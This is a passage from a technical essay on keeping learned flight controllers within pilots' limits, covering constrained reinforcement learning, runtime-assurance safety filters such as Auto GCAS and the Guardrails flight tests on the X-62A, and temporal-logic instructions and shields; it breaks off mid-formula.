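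Budget tracking suits limits that a flight can use up, such as a maximum number of minutes in light icing. It is less useful for an altitude floor, because when the budget is zero, *z* stays at zero until the first violation and doesn't indicate that one is near. The policy needs the aircraft's height above the floor as an input. Limits that must hold at every step can also be hard to compute with. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) notes that McMahan and Zhu found algorithms for such limits in 2024 but also proved results about how hard the problem is.

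### Changing the limit after training

All of these methods can train a policy for one fixed limit, but a captain sets limits during the flight. A constraint-conditioned policy therefore takes the limit as an input, as a goal-conditioned policy takes the goal. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) writes this policy as π(*a* | *s*, *ε*), where *ε* is now the cost budget.

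The obvious way to build a policy that can follow different constraint budgets is to add the budget, *ε*, to its inputs and train it with a Lagrangian method. Yao and colleagues tried this with budgets of 20, 40 and 60, then tested the policies on budgets from 10 to 70. On two simulated drone tasks, the policies exceeded their budgets by an average of 9 to 20 units. Three training budgets were apparently too few for the policies to learn how to adjust their behavior to *ε*.

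Their own method first learns to predict how reward and cost vary with the budget. It then calculates the best actions within each of many budgets and trains the policy to imitate them. The average excess on the drone tasks fell to about 0.3 units, which is a large improvement, but the policy still went over some of its limits. On a task with a four-legged robot, the policy went further over budget than a simple blend of policies trained for single budgets.

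Varying the limit during training helps a policy keep to new limits, just as varying the goal helps it with new goals. When Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a budget of 60 and tested them with budgets of 40 and 80, some runs exceeded the budget. Policies trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 did better.

Policies that learn from recordings also face the problem that few recorded flights may have been both safe and efficient. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies that take a target reward and a target cost and imitate recorded runs that achieved both. Such a policy tries to match the target cost, although the user means it as a maximum. Bai and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the results can stray from the targets, which grows as matching runs become rarer in the data. A request for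 high reward at very low cost, which is what most users want, may therefore be the least reliable. Their remedy adds a self-adjusting penalty on cost and gives more weight to good recordings. It improved the balance of reward and cost on a standard benchmark, and a single policy could be used with several cost limits.

Strict limits remain the hardest to keep. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested one trained agent under different budgets. Its average cost was within the limit on 33 tasks under the loosest budgets but on only 18 under the tightest.

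Even a policy trained only on safe examples can break its constraints. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) set position limits for robot arms so that every training example fell inside them. After training on these examples, one policy stayed within the limits on 84% of steps when lifting a pot, but on only 20% when placing a shoe.

Most of this work varies how much violation the policy may incur but keeps the definition of a violation fixed. Captains rarely give an allowance such as "spend up to 40 seconds below the floor". They usually give a new floor or a newly closed area, which changes what counts as a violation. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) reports that current methods adapt poorly to such changes. Its method retrains one small part of the network, which is quick but must still be done before the policy can follow the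 new limit. A floor could instead be an input to the policy, but a closed area of arbitrary shape is harder to represent this way.

Another option is to leave the policy as it is and change how it produces its commands. *CS-Pi* (2026) does this for robots whose policies generate an action by gradually refining random noise. If an action would break a new limit, such as not touching a wine glass, the program moves it to a permitted one. If the policy would rarely produce that new action, the program adds back some noise and the policy refines it again. *AnySafe* (2025) uses a separate safety filter whose limit can be changed. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) builds a correcting layer into a drone's policy and trains the two together. Every acceleration the drone received was within the limit, although about two-thirds of those the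 policy proposed were outside it.

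## Can a separate safety filter hold a learned controller to the pilot's limits?

Engineers can put a separate safety filter around the learned policy, rather than build a correcting layer into it as was done in the drone. They treat the policy as untrusted, and the filter checks each command before it moves the control surfaces. This can work well for limits such as an altitude floor, provided the aircraft can still stay within the limit when the pilot sets it. The filter does not make the policy fly where the pilot wants to go.

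### A monitor, a backup and a rule for stepping in

In the general arrangement, called runtime assurance, a trusted monitor tracks how close the aircraft is to breaking a limit, and a rule determines when a backup controller takes over. The backup flies a simple manoeuvre that engineers have checked thoroughly, such as levelling off. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) credits an earlier design called Simplex with formalising the idea, by pairing a high-performance controller with a verified one that takes over when safety is at risk. This is useful for learned flight because engineers only have to verify the monitor, the backup and the rule, which are far simpler than a neural network, and they can retrain the policy without repeating that work.

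The US Air Force has used a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16s since 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the system uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it. In one case a student pilot lost consciousness during a hard manoeuvre, and the system was already recovering the aircraft when the student came round and pulled up harder.

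Lockheed Martin, which helped develop Auto GCAS, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli arm gave the same figures as minimums in December 2026, while announcing that Israel would fit the system to its own F-16s. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy is also about to start installing it. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), another developer, estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind. These figures don't include how often the system has pulled up needlessly, which matters a good deal to the pilots who fly with it.

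Auto GCAS guards only against hitting the ground, and the only directive it accepts is the override. But its monitor compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, which doesn't depend on whether a person or a neural network is flying. To enforce a captain's limits, a filter would have to compare the path with an altitude floor or closed area that someone set a minute ago.

### Which states are safe

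An aircraft above its altitude floor may already be descending too fast for its backup to level it off in time. Suppose the floor is 10,000 feet and the aircraft is at 11,000, descending at 3,000 feet per minute. If the backup levels off at 0.03 g, as gently as an autopilot capturing an altitude, it needs about 1,290 feet and the aircraft goes through the floor. Pulling up at 0.25 g takes only about 155 feet, so the aircraft levels off well above the floor.

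Control engineers therefore look for a forward invariant set of states, meaning one that an aircraft starting inside never leaves while a given controller is flying. A state includes everything relevant about the aircraft's motion, such as its altitude, speed and bank angle. The set of all states above 10,000 feet usually isn't forward invariant, because it includes an aircraft at 10,050 feet in a steep dive, so a usable safe set must exclude such states.

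Calculating the largest possible safe set is impractical for anything as complicated as an aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used the backup-set method, which finds a smaller one by prediction. During the flight, a program repeats these steps:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the backup manoeuvre started now.
2. It finds the smallest margin to any limit along that path.
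3. It checks that the path ends in a condition that the backup can maintain indefinitely without breaking a limit.

The program then computes

*h* = min(smallest margin along the path, margin by which the final state passes the check in step 3).

The state is safe if *h* is zero or more. Leaving aside the final check, the aircraft at 11,000 feet has an *h* of 845 feet with the firmer backup and −290 feet with the gentle one. The guarantee holds because, from any safe state, the aircraft can fly the backup manoeuvre without breaking a limit and end up somewhere it can stay. A gentler backup makes the safe set smaller, so the filter has to act sooner.

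### Blending two commands

Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in full control until it takes over completely. Guardrails, the filter that Singletary and colleagues built, mixes the two commands instead:

*u* = (1 − λ)·*u*_desired + λ·*u*_backup, with λ = exp(−β·max(0, *h*)).

Here *u*_desired is the command from the pilot or the policy, *u*_backup is the backup's command, and β is a positive number that sets how late the filter acts. When *h* is large, λ is close to 0 and the desired command passes through almost unchanged. At *h* = 0, λ is 1 and the backup is in full control.

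Suppose β is 1/200 per foot. The pilot pushes the nose down and asks for a load factor (lift divided by weight) of 0.5 g, while the backup would hold 1 g.

| Margin *h* | λ | Load factor commanded |
|---|---|---|
| 600 feet (3/β) | 0.05 | 0.52 g |
| 200 feet (1/β) | 0.37 | 0.68 g |
| 0 feet | 1 | 1 g |

Under mild mathematical conditions, this mixture keeps the aircraft in the safe set whatever the pilot or policy commands, because the backup has full control by the time the aircraft reaches the edge of that set.

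Guardrails draws on the theory of control barrier functions. A barrier function *h* is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and some command must always be available that satisfies

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α(*h*) grows with *h* and is zero when *h* is. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large but not when it is small. If *h* is the height above the floor and α(*h*) is 0.1*h* per second, an aircraft 1,000 feet above the floor may descend at up to 100 feet per second. At 100 feet above, it may descend at 10 feet per second, and at the floor it may not descend at all. Most filters of this type search at each moment for the command closest to the desired one that meets the condition. Guardrails blends the commands to avoid this computation, which becomes demanding for a detailed model of an aircraft.

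### Fourteen tests on a fighter

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 modified for testing flight-control software. They published the results in March 2026. As far as they know, nobody had flown a controller based on barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft before. They completed 14 test points over five flights, and some required the pilot to try to break the limits.

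The altitude test set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The pilot pushed against both, and the aircraft stayed between them. λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control, and λ dropped quickly when the pilot turned back towards the middle of the range.

In another test the pilot flew straight at a geofence, the software boundary of a closed area. Guardrails banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to the fence. For about 25 seconds the pilot tried to roll towards the fence, with very little effect. In the longest test, the pilot spent ten minutes trying to break the fence, floor and load-factor limits in combination, and the aircraft stayed above the floor and out of the closed area.

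The load-factor limits held less exactly. Guardrails kept the commanded load factor between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured value overshot by fractions of a g because the real aircraft responded less precisely than the model. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. A firmer filter would reduce this but leave the pilot with less control. Guardrails also began to intervene fairly far above the altitude floor. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which none of the limits covered.

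A human flew every test. A pilot trying hard to break the limits is a fairly good stand-in for a bad policy, but a network could produce patterns of commands that no pilot would think of. The sample is also small. Even if the fourteen successes were a random sample of the conditions that matter, the failure rate could be as high as 19% at 95% confidence. Most of the case for Guardrails therefore has to rest on the mathematics, which depends on its assumptions.

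### Putting a neural network underneath

Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, put a safety filter over a learned controller, but only in simulation. The controller was a neural network that had learned to hold a given altitude, heading and speed in a detailed model of the X-62A. When they pointed the aircraft at another one, the filter changed the network's commands enough to avoid a collision. The filter used a much simpler model of the aircraft than the simulator did, which suggests that the method tolerates some modelling error. However, the test covered only one scenario, and they tuned the filter by hand to keep the aircraft within other limits, such as its angle of attack, that the guarantee did not cover.

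In their other simulations, safety depended heavily on the choice of barrier function. One version could avoid another aircraft but might fail to keep out of a closed area, because it never used roll to turn away. A more carefully constructed version used all the controls and could do both tasks.

Another approach is to cap what the learned part can do in the first place. Sayyed and Sinha (2026), in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control*, trained a policy to recover a simulated F-18 from a spin. They put bounds on its command and added a conventional one:

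*u* = *u*_learned + ζ·*u*_robust.

The second term comes from sliding-mode control, which pushes a system firmly towards a target state despite disturbances. The switch ζ goes to 1 when the error in any of three controlled angles exceeds 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees, and returns to 0 once the error falls below a lower threshold. In 1,000 runs from random starting conditions, the aircraft nearly always settled within half a degree of the commanded angle of attack. In a separate spin test, the combined controller recovered about as fast as the policy alone, and the sliding-mode controller alone took 8 to 10 seconds longer.

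The stability proof applies only if ζ*ε* exceeds the largest error in the learned command plus the largest disturbance, where *ε* is part of the conventional controller's gain. This is impossible when ζ is 0, so the proof doesn't cover periods when the learned policy flies alone. Sayyed and Sinha argue that errors stay small enough during these periods, but their evidence is from simulation. The design also steers the aircraft to a target attitude without limiting altitude, so an aircraft could recover from its spin and still end up below the captain's minimum altitude.

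A learned controller that adapts to make the aircraft follow a target may also work against its filter, registering the filter's changes as errors and issuing stronger commands to counter them. To avoid this, Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, changed the reference behaviour that the controller follows. They tested the result on a model of a fixed-wing aircraft.

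### What the guarantee assumes

The proof for Guardrails applies to a model in which the aircraft is a single point, there is no wind, and roll rate and load factor follow commands with a simple lag. The overshoots in load factor came from a mismatch between the model and the aircraft's behaviour. They were harmless, but ice on the wings or a damaged tail could make the mismatch much larger. Engineers can add a margin to each limit, but the filter then intervenes earlier. When the aircraft's behaviour is too uncertain to predict exactly, as in some test flights, *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) proposes alerts that engineers calibrate on simulated flights. The alerts come with a statistical assurance, but the pilot still has to act on them.

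The filter also needs to know where the aircraft is. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and its terrain database, according to AFRL, so an error in either could make it pull up too late or for no reason. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated about 65 delivery drones on crossing routes, each with a learned policy that could slow it down, hold its speed or speed it up. To represent degraded satellite navigation, they corrupted the position and speed data so that other drones seemed further away than they were.

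Zongo and Wei compared two remedies that used the same worst-case estimate of the other drones' positions and speeds. The first was a conventional filter, which checked each action against a barrier condition and replaced any that failed. It made almost no difference to safety. The second gave the estimate to the policy and let it choose its own action, which cut near-collisions by 90%. The gap is probably due in large part to the filter checking only one second ahead, while the policy had learned to slow down early. So a filter can be worse at keeping clear of traffic than the policy it overrules. But correcting the policy's inputs gives up the main advantage of runtime assurance, because safety then depends on the learned policy again.

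The guarantee also holds only if the aircraft can fly the backup manoeuvre. In Guardrails, this is a level 180-degree turn, which needs room to turn and enough thrust to hold altitude. An aircraft may lack the thrust after an engine failure, or the room in a narrow valley. If the model omits the failed engine or the valley, the filter will still calculate a comfortable margin. Molnar and colleagues' earlier filter similarly assumed that the aircraft could carry out commands of any size. They acknowledge that capping the commands, or relaxing the safety condition when no permitted command satisfies it, loses the formal guarantee.

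### When limits conflict

Guardrails combines several limits by taking the smallest margin. This detects whether the aircraft is keeping to all of them, but doesn't ensure that it can continue to do so. In a level turn at bank angle φ and speed *V*, the load factor *n* and the turn radius *R* are

*n* = 1 / cos φ and *R* = *V*² / (*g* tan φ),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. In one test, Guardrails banked the X-62A to 75 degrees beside the fence. Holding altitude at that angle takes about 3.9 g, just inside the 4 g limit. If the pilot had set a limit of 2 g, the steepest possible level turn would have been 60 degrees, with a radius more than twice as large. A pilot who lowers the load-factor limit for comfort therefore also makes the filter turn away from closed areas much sooner, perhaps without realising it.

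Sometimes no manoeuvre satisfies every limit, as when an aircraft with a failed engine can't stay above its altitude floor. The smallest margin is then a poor guide to which limit to break, because the margins may be in different units, such as feet, seconds and g. Being 200 feet too low gives a bigger number than being half a g over the load limit, but it isn't necessarily more dangerous. Unless the designer deliberately chooses a common scale for the margins, which limit takes priority will depend on the units used.

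It seems better to rank the limits beforehand, for instance with terrain first, then closed airspace, then comfort, and to tell the captain which limit is about to be relaxed. Hazards can also conflict, since pulling up to avoid the ground could put a fighter in another aircraft's path. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) describes a system that combines ground and air collision avoidance, which at least lets a single program account for both dangers.

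### A limit the aircraft is already about to break

All these guarantees require the aircraft to start inside the safe set. A new directive can change the set instantly and leave the aircraft outside it. Suppose air traffic control closes an area whose edge is 3 nautical miles ahead of an airliner flying straight towards it at 400 knots. A level turn at 30 degrees of bank has a radius of about 4 nautical miles, so the airliner will go about a mile into the closed area whichever way it turns. The filter can limit the incursion but not prevent it.

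Molnar and colleagues' method allows limits that change smoothly over time, so it could in principle keep an aircraft clear of a drifting storm. It doesn't cover an altitude floor that jumps from 5,000 to 10,000 feet when the captain turns a knob. When such a jump leaves no safe action, Zongo and Wei's filter picks the one that violates the safety condition least.

Guardrails' formula sets λ to 1 whenever *h* is negative, which gives the backup full control. This is reasonable for the closed area, because the backup turns the aircraft round, but it could go badly wrong for an altitude floor. Suppose the captain sets a floor of 10,000 feet while flying at 9,500. Taken literally, the formula would give control to a backup that maintains the current altitude, so the captain's command to climb would have no effect. The captain would have to disconnect the filter to climb to the floor. A designer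 could avoid this by giving the filter a different backup for recovering from a broken limit, in this case a climb.

Designers could also catch the problem when the captain enters the limit, by having the program that computes *h* test the new limit before the filter enforces it. If *h* is negative, the display could show how far the aircraft will overshoot and offer alternatives, such as a steeper turn or a floor that rises with the aircraft as it climbs. The Guardrails flights tested only fixed limits, so they don't show how well this would work with a busy pilot.

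### Why a filter can't supply the goal

The filter passes the policy's commands through almost unchanged when the aircraft is far from any limit. If the captain picks a new destination and the policy keeps flying to the old one, the filter won't correct it while the aircraft stays within its limits. A policy can circle at 20,000 feet until the fuel runs low and still stay above the altitude floor, outside the closed areas and within the load-factor limits the whole time.

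Engineers can turn part of a goal into a limit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* notes that most filters check only whether a vehicle is safe from moment to moment. Its method also checks whether a command would leave the vehicle able to complete its remaining checkpoints within its remaining budget. A similar filter on an airliner could reject any detour that would leave too little fuel to reach the hospital airport. But the learned policy could still waste fuel until it reached that minimum, and the conventional backup system would then have to carry out the captain's directive to fly there.

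Preferences are no easier to enforce this way, because a request for a smoother ride doesn't forbid any particular command. A veto is more promising, because the filter could treat "not left" as a limit on banking to the left until the captain lifts it, provided that the backup can turn right. An instruction to stay above 10,000 feet "until the approach" also depends on the order of events, which shields built from temporal logic are designed to handle.

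## Can directives about order and timing be given to a learned policy?

A captain might tell a learned assistant to pass waypoint A before waypoint B, never enter zone C, and reach the hold (the oval pattern that aircraft fly while they wait) within ten minutes. No single target can express these instructions. At the same point in the sky, the aircraft should turn towards A if it hasn't been there yet and towards B if it has, so the policy needs a record of what it has already done. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, provides this record. In simulation, learned policies can follow many temporal formulas that were not used in training, but they still fail far more often than a pilot would accept from an autopilot control.

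### Writing the instruction as a formula

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for checking computer systems. It starts from statements that are true or false at each moment. Here *a* means that the aircraft is at A, *b* that it is at B, and *c* that it is inside zone C. LTL joins these with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and adds four operators for time:

- **X φ (next).** φ is true at the next step.
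- **F φ (eventually).** φ is true now or at some later step.
- **G φ (always).** φ is true now and at every later step.
- **ψ U φ (until).** φ becomes true at some step, and ψ is true at every step before that.

The untimed part of the captain's instruction becomes

(¬*b* U *a*) ∧ F *b* ∧ G ¬*c*.

The first part keeps the aircraft away from B until it has passed A, the second sends it to B, and the third keeps it out of C. Whoever writes the formula must decide whether the aircraft has to go to B at all, a choice the captain may not have noticed. Without F *b*, an aircraft that passed A and never went to B would satisfy the formula.

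"Stay above 10,000 feet until the approach" has a similar problem, because U requires the approach to happen. If the aircraft never starts one, the formula counts as broken even though the aircraft stayed above 10,000 feet. A variant called weak until (W) drops that requirement.

### An automaton that remembers

A program can turn any LTL formula into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. After each step, the program checks which statements are true and updates the state. The captain's formula needs only three states, plus one for failure.

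| State | What remains | Next state | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass A, then B, and avoid C | 2, on reaching A | On reaching B or entering C |
| 2 | Pass B and avoid C | 3, on reaching B | On entering C |
| 3 | Avoid C | None | On entering C |

The policy takes the automaton's state *q* as an input, so *a* = π(*s*, *q*), where *a* is now the action. The policy doesn't need its own memory, because *q* holds everything about the past that matters for the instruction.

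Another way to keep track is progression, which rewrites the formula after each event. Once the aircraft has passed A, the remaining formula is F *b* ∧ G ¬*c*. This helps when the captain changes part of the instruction. If zone C reopens then, the program can delete G ¬*c* and leave F *b*. A program that edited the original formula and started again would send the aircraft back to A.

Both methods need a labelling function, the program that decides whether *a*, *b* and *c* are true. Most of this research assumes that the function is known and correct. This assumption is reasonable for a waypoint with coordinates, but less so for "clear of the storm".

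### Numbers and deadlines

LTL can express order but cannot directly express feet or minutes. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds both. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as altitude − 5,000 ≥ 0, and its operators have time limits. If *h* means that the aircraft is at the hold, the captain's deadline is F₍₀,₁₀₎ *h*, with the time in minutes.

STL also gives each flight a robustness score, which is positive if the flight satisfied the formula with some margin and negative if the flight violated it. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, "eventually" takes the largest, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "not" flips the sign. For example, if the formula is "always stay above 5,000 feet" and an aircraft is recorded at 5,400, 5,150 and 4,950 feet, the margins are 400, 150 and −50 feet. The score is −50 because the aircraft was 50 feet below the limit at its lowest recorded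 point.

The score doesn't depend on how long a violation lasted, so one second at 4,950 feet scores the same as ten minutes. Combining an altitude limit with a distance also means comparing feet with miles, the same problem Guardrails had with its smallest margin.

*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) handles deadlines by adding a countdown timer to the policy's input. It also shows how a policy can fail without a deadline. If the aircraft could reach the hold in a single step from anywhere, going now and waiting would both have a perfect achievable score, because the aircraft could always go at the next step. A policy that picks the action with the best achievable score may therefore wait forever.

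### Following formulas the policy has never seen

Captains can combine waypoints, areas and times in too many ways for engineers to train a policy for each. In *LTL2Action*, Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) trained one policy that takes the formula as an input, and worked with sets of up to about 10³⁹ possible tasks. A neural network processes the formula as a tree of operators, and progression updates the formula as the agent acts. The policy earns a reward only when nothing remains to be done. This rules out "never enter C", because that obligation never ends. The captain would have to say "stay out of C until you reach the hold" instead.

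Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, moved more of the logic outside the network. Their policy never sees a formula. It learns to follow sequences of things to reach and things to avoid, which for the captain would be "reach A while avoiding B and C, then reach B while avoiding C". The method works as follows:

1. In training, the program draws random sequences, starting with short ones. The policy earns 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for touching something it should be avoiding at that stage.
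2. When a new formula arrives, the program builds its automaton and lists the paths that would satisfy it.
3. The program turns each path into a sequence and uses the learned value function to pick the one that looks most promising from the current situation.
4. The policy follows that sequence until the automaton changes state, and the program then picks again.

Jackermeier and Abate tested this on 16 complex tasks in three simulated worlds, including a grid of letters and a space where a robot moves among coloured zones. DeepLTL succeeded in 86 to 100% of runs, depending on the task, and LTL2Action in 7 to 100%.

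Researchers disagree about how far ahead the policy should look. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) argues that a policy copes better with new formulas if it considers only the current subgoal. Its method, GenZ-LTL, can also look for an alternative when a subgoal proves impossible. In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) let the policy consider later subgoals too. They tested both methods in a world where entering a purple zone made every green zone disappear. On three tasks that required planning around this, GenZ-LTL succeeded 49 to 65% of the time and their method 92 to 94%. On the other five tasks in that world, the two methods were about equally successful and GenZ-LTL was quicker.

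I think the case for looking ahead is stronger for an aircraft, because it can't stop and turn on the spot. It might pass A on a heading from which every possible turn towards B crosses zone C.

Long instructions cause a different problem. If a captain lists ten waypoints to visit in any order, the automaton needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states just to track which ones the aircraft has visited. DeepLTL has to build the whole automaton before it acts. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) reports that on several sets of larger tasks, DeepLTL produced no action within ten minutes, the captain's entire deadline. The paper's method builds each state only when the agent reaches it. On the hardest set, where automata averaged 1,162 states, it built about seven states per run and succeeded 79% of the time.

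These success rates count both running out of time and entering a forbidden zone as failures, although the difference would matter a great deal to a captain.

Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, leave the formula out of training. Their policy proposes several courses of action, a second network predicts what each would achieve, and an automaton scores the proposals. They report reliable results in simulation and on a real robot. The method lets engineers add new instructions without retraining, but it can choose only among the courses of action the policy proposes.

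### From warehouse drones to a cockpit

*Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to flight. It adds an STL formula to the inputs of a large pretrained model that produces movements from camera images and a plain-language task. A simulated quadcopter had to visit regions of a warehouse in order while its position satisfied the formula.

| Formulas tested | Satisfied without seeing the formula | Satisfied with the formula as input |
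|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 41.3% | 82.0% |
| New numbers, familiar structure | 50.0% | 74.8% |
| New structure | 56.8% | 82.0% |

The middle column is a baseline, showing that a drone with no information about the formula still satisfied it about half the time. The formula clearly changed the drone's behaviour, but the policy still broke about a quarter of the formulas with new numbers. The new structures came from only three templates, so the 82% in the last row is weak evidence of how well the policy follows unfamiliar instructions in general.

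Wang and colleagues trained the policy on pairs of flights, one that satisfied a formula and one that broke it. They also tried training it to maximise the robustness score directly. When they weighted the score heavily, the drone satisfied 78.8% of the training formulas, but its success rate on the original task fell from 90.5% to 45%. Training on pairs reduced task success by at most 1.8 percentage points.

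The form of the input also affects performance. Wang and colleagues' policy satisfied 82.0% of the training formulas when it received them as graphs, but 66.5% when it received them as text. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) similarly reports that formulas worked better than plain language on a simulated robot arm. Its best model found a valid path for 87% of tasks with a fixed order, but for only 53% when the formula left part of the order open. Both figures are generous because a task counted as solved if any of 256 candidate paths worked.

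This work is far from use in a cockpit. The simulator moved Wang and colleagues' drone by updating its position, so the policy never had to operate the controls. The policy also committed to about four seconds of movement before taking a new observation. The network that takes formulas as input has no symbol for "until", so it could not accept the captain's floor "until the approach" as written. The method also assumes that the formula never conflicts with the task.

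A conventional flight management system already stores "A, then B" as a route. Designers could similarly keep the automaton outside the learned policy and give the policy one target at a time. A planner with a map would then have to check that each leg leaves room for the next. This design seems easier to test for waypoint instructions, because engineers can check the order without examining the network.

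### Shields

A policy that has learned to follow a formula may still break it. A shield is a monitor, compiled from the formula, that prevents such violations. It tracks the state of the formula's automaton, predicts where each available action would lead, and blocks those that would break the formula or make a violation unavoidable. Unlike a filter with a fixed closed area, a shield can forbid entry to B only until the aircraft has passed A.

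The prediction requires a model of the aircraft. Beirami and Islam (2026), in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, built a simple one for a simulated F-16 whose learned policy controlled the throttle. The formula required the airspeed to stay within 5% of its target for the last ten seconds of a one-minute run. The model predicted the next airspeed as a weighted sum of the current airspeed, engine power and throttle setting, and its errors on earlier runs were used to set a margin around each prediction. The shield predicted six steps ahead and, if possible, chose a throttle setting that would satisfy the formula even in the worst case within that margin.

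In normal conditions, the policy satisfied the formula in every run, with or without the shield. The shield increased the time the policy took to respond to a new target speed from 2.3 to 6.3 seconds. Beirami and Islam then tightened the band to 2% for the last five seconds and added noise, delays, a throttle limit, a different aerodynamic model and a sudden change of target. Under these conditions, the policy satisfied the formula in 12 of 20 runs without the shield and 19 of 20 with it. With a simpler filter that only limited how fast the throttle could move, it satisfied the formula in 15 of 20, and so few runs can't show whether the shield is better than this filter.

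The result is encouraging, but the simulation varied only airspeed and engine power. The margin was also set to cover the prediction error only 70% of the time, and those errors were measured in normal conditions. Any statistical assurance from the shield is therefore weak when the aircraft behaves unusually.

A method by So and colleagues also protects the goal, not just the limits. It checks whether the aircraft could still satisfy the whole formula after each action, and intervenes if it couldn't. In a demonstration on a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, an ordinary filter that enforced only safety kept the drone safe but let it break the rest of the formula, while with the new filter it satisfied the whole formula. But the guarantee assumes no wind and a model that predicts each movement exactly, and the policy could still wander until the aircraft could barely reach the hold.

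### What no learner can guarantee

If engineers don't have such a model, the policy has to learn from trials how its actions affect whether the formula is satisfied. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee a near-best policy after a limited number of trials unless a fixed number of steps always settles whether the formula is true. A near-best policy is one whose chance of satisfying the formula is close to the best possible. The guarantee must hold with high probability in any environment, and the limit on trials may depend only on the required accuracy and confidence, the formula, and the numbers of situations and actions.

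Their explanation uses two nearly identical worlds. An agent in state *g* has two buttons and must eventually reach state *h*. In the first world, each press of button 1 leads to *h* with a small probability *p*, and each press of button 2 leads to a trap, *q*, with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. In the second world, the buttons are swapped. An agent that keeps pressing the right button is certain to reach *h* eventually, and one that keeps pressing the wrong button is certain to end up in the trap.

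Until the learner sees a press that leads somewhere, it can only guess which world it is in. The chance of seeing one in *N* presses is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

With 1,000 presses, the chance of finding out is 63% if *p* is one in a thousand and 0.1% if *p* is one in a million. To be right 95% of the time in both worlds, the learner needs at least about 2,300 presses for the first value of *p* and 2.3 million for the second. Because the learner isn't given *p*, no number of presses is enough for every value. "Never reach *q*" fails for the same reason.

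A deadline removes the problem, because events too rare for the learner to see are also too rare to matter before the deadline. Suppose the agent must reach *h* within 600 steps. If *p* is one in a million, even the right button succeeds only 0.06% of the time, so choosing the wrong one makes almost no difference. If *p* is one in a thousand, the right button succeeds 45% of the time, and the learner can probably identify it within a few thousand presses.

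An algorithm can therefore learn to satisfy the captain's "within ten minutes" formula with a guarantee, but there is no such guarantee for "eventually" or "never". Since flights end, designers can replace "never enter C" with "don't enter C in the next five hours". At ten commands a second, that is 180,000 steps, and the longer the period, the rarer the events the learner has to discover. Even a near-optimal policy may disobey, because the best possible policy might satisfy the formula only 90% of the time.

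Yang and colleagues list other ways to avoid the limit, such as knowing the smallest probability that matters. Engineers know a lot about how aircraft fly, so the theorem's worst case is probably too pessimistic for ordinary manoeuvres, though less so for rare failures.

Many algorithms avoid the problem by changing the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes a series of automaton-based rewards as substitutes that match the original formula only in a limit that training can't reach. Jackermeier and Abate deliberately used a reward that favours finishing sooner, even if this slightly lowers the chance of satisfying the formula. That is sensible for a warehouse robot, but a captain would usually accept a later finish for a better chance of satisfying the formula.

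### Who writes the formula?

Pilots will not type a formula such as (¬*b* U *a*) ∧ F *b* ∧ G ¬*c* during a descent. Software could translate their speech into formulas, but it might make mistakes. Alternatively, the cockpit could offer a menu of templates with blanks for waypoints, areas and times, such as "pass __ before __", "stay out of __ until __" and "reach __ within __ minutes".

There is some evidence that a short menu would go a long way. Luvini, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control*, wrote the obligations of pilots and air traffic controllers as formulas and needed only five recurring patterns. One is

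G(α → F≤δ β),

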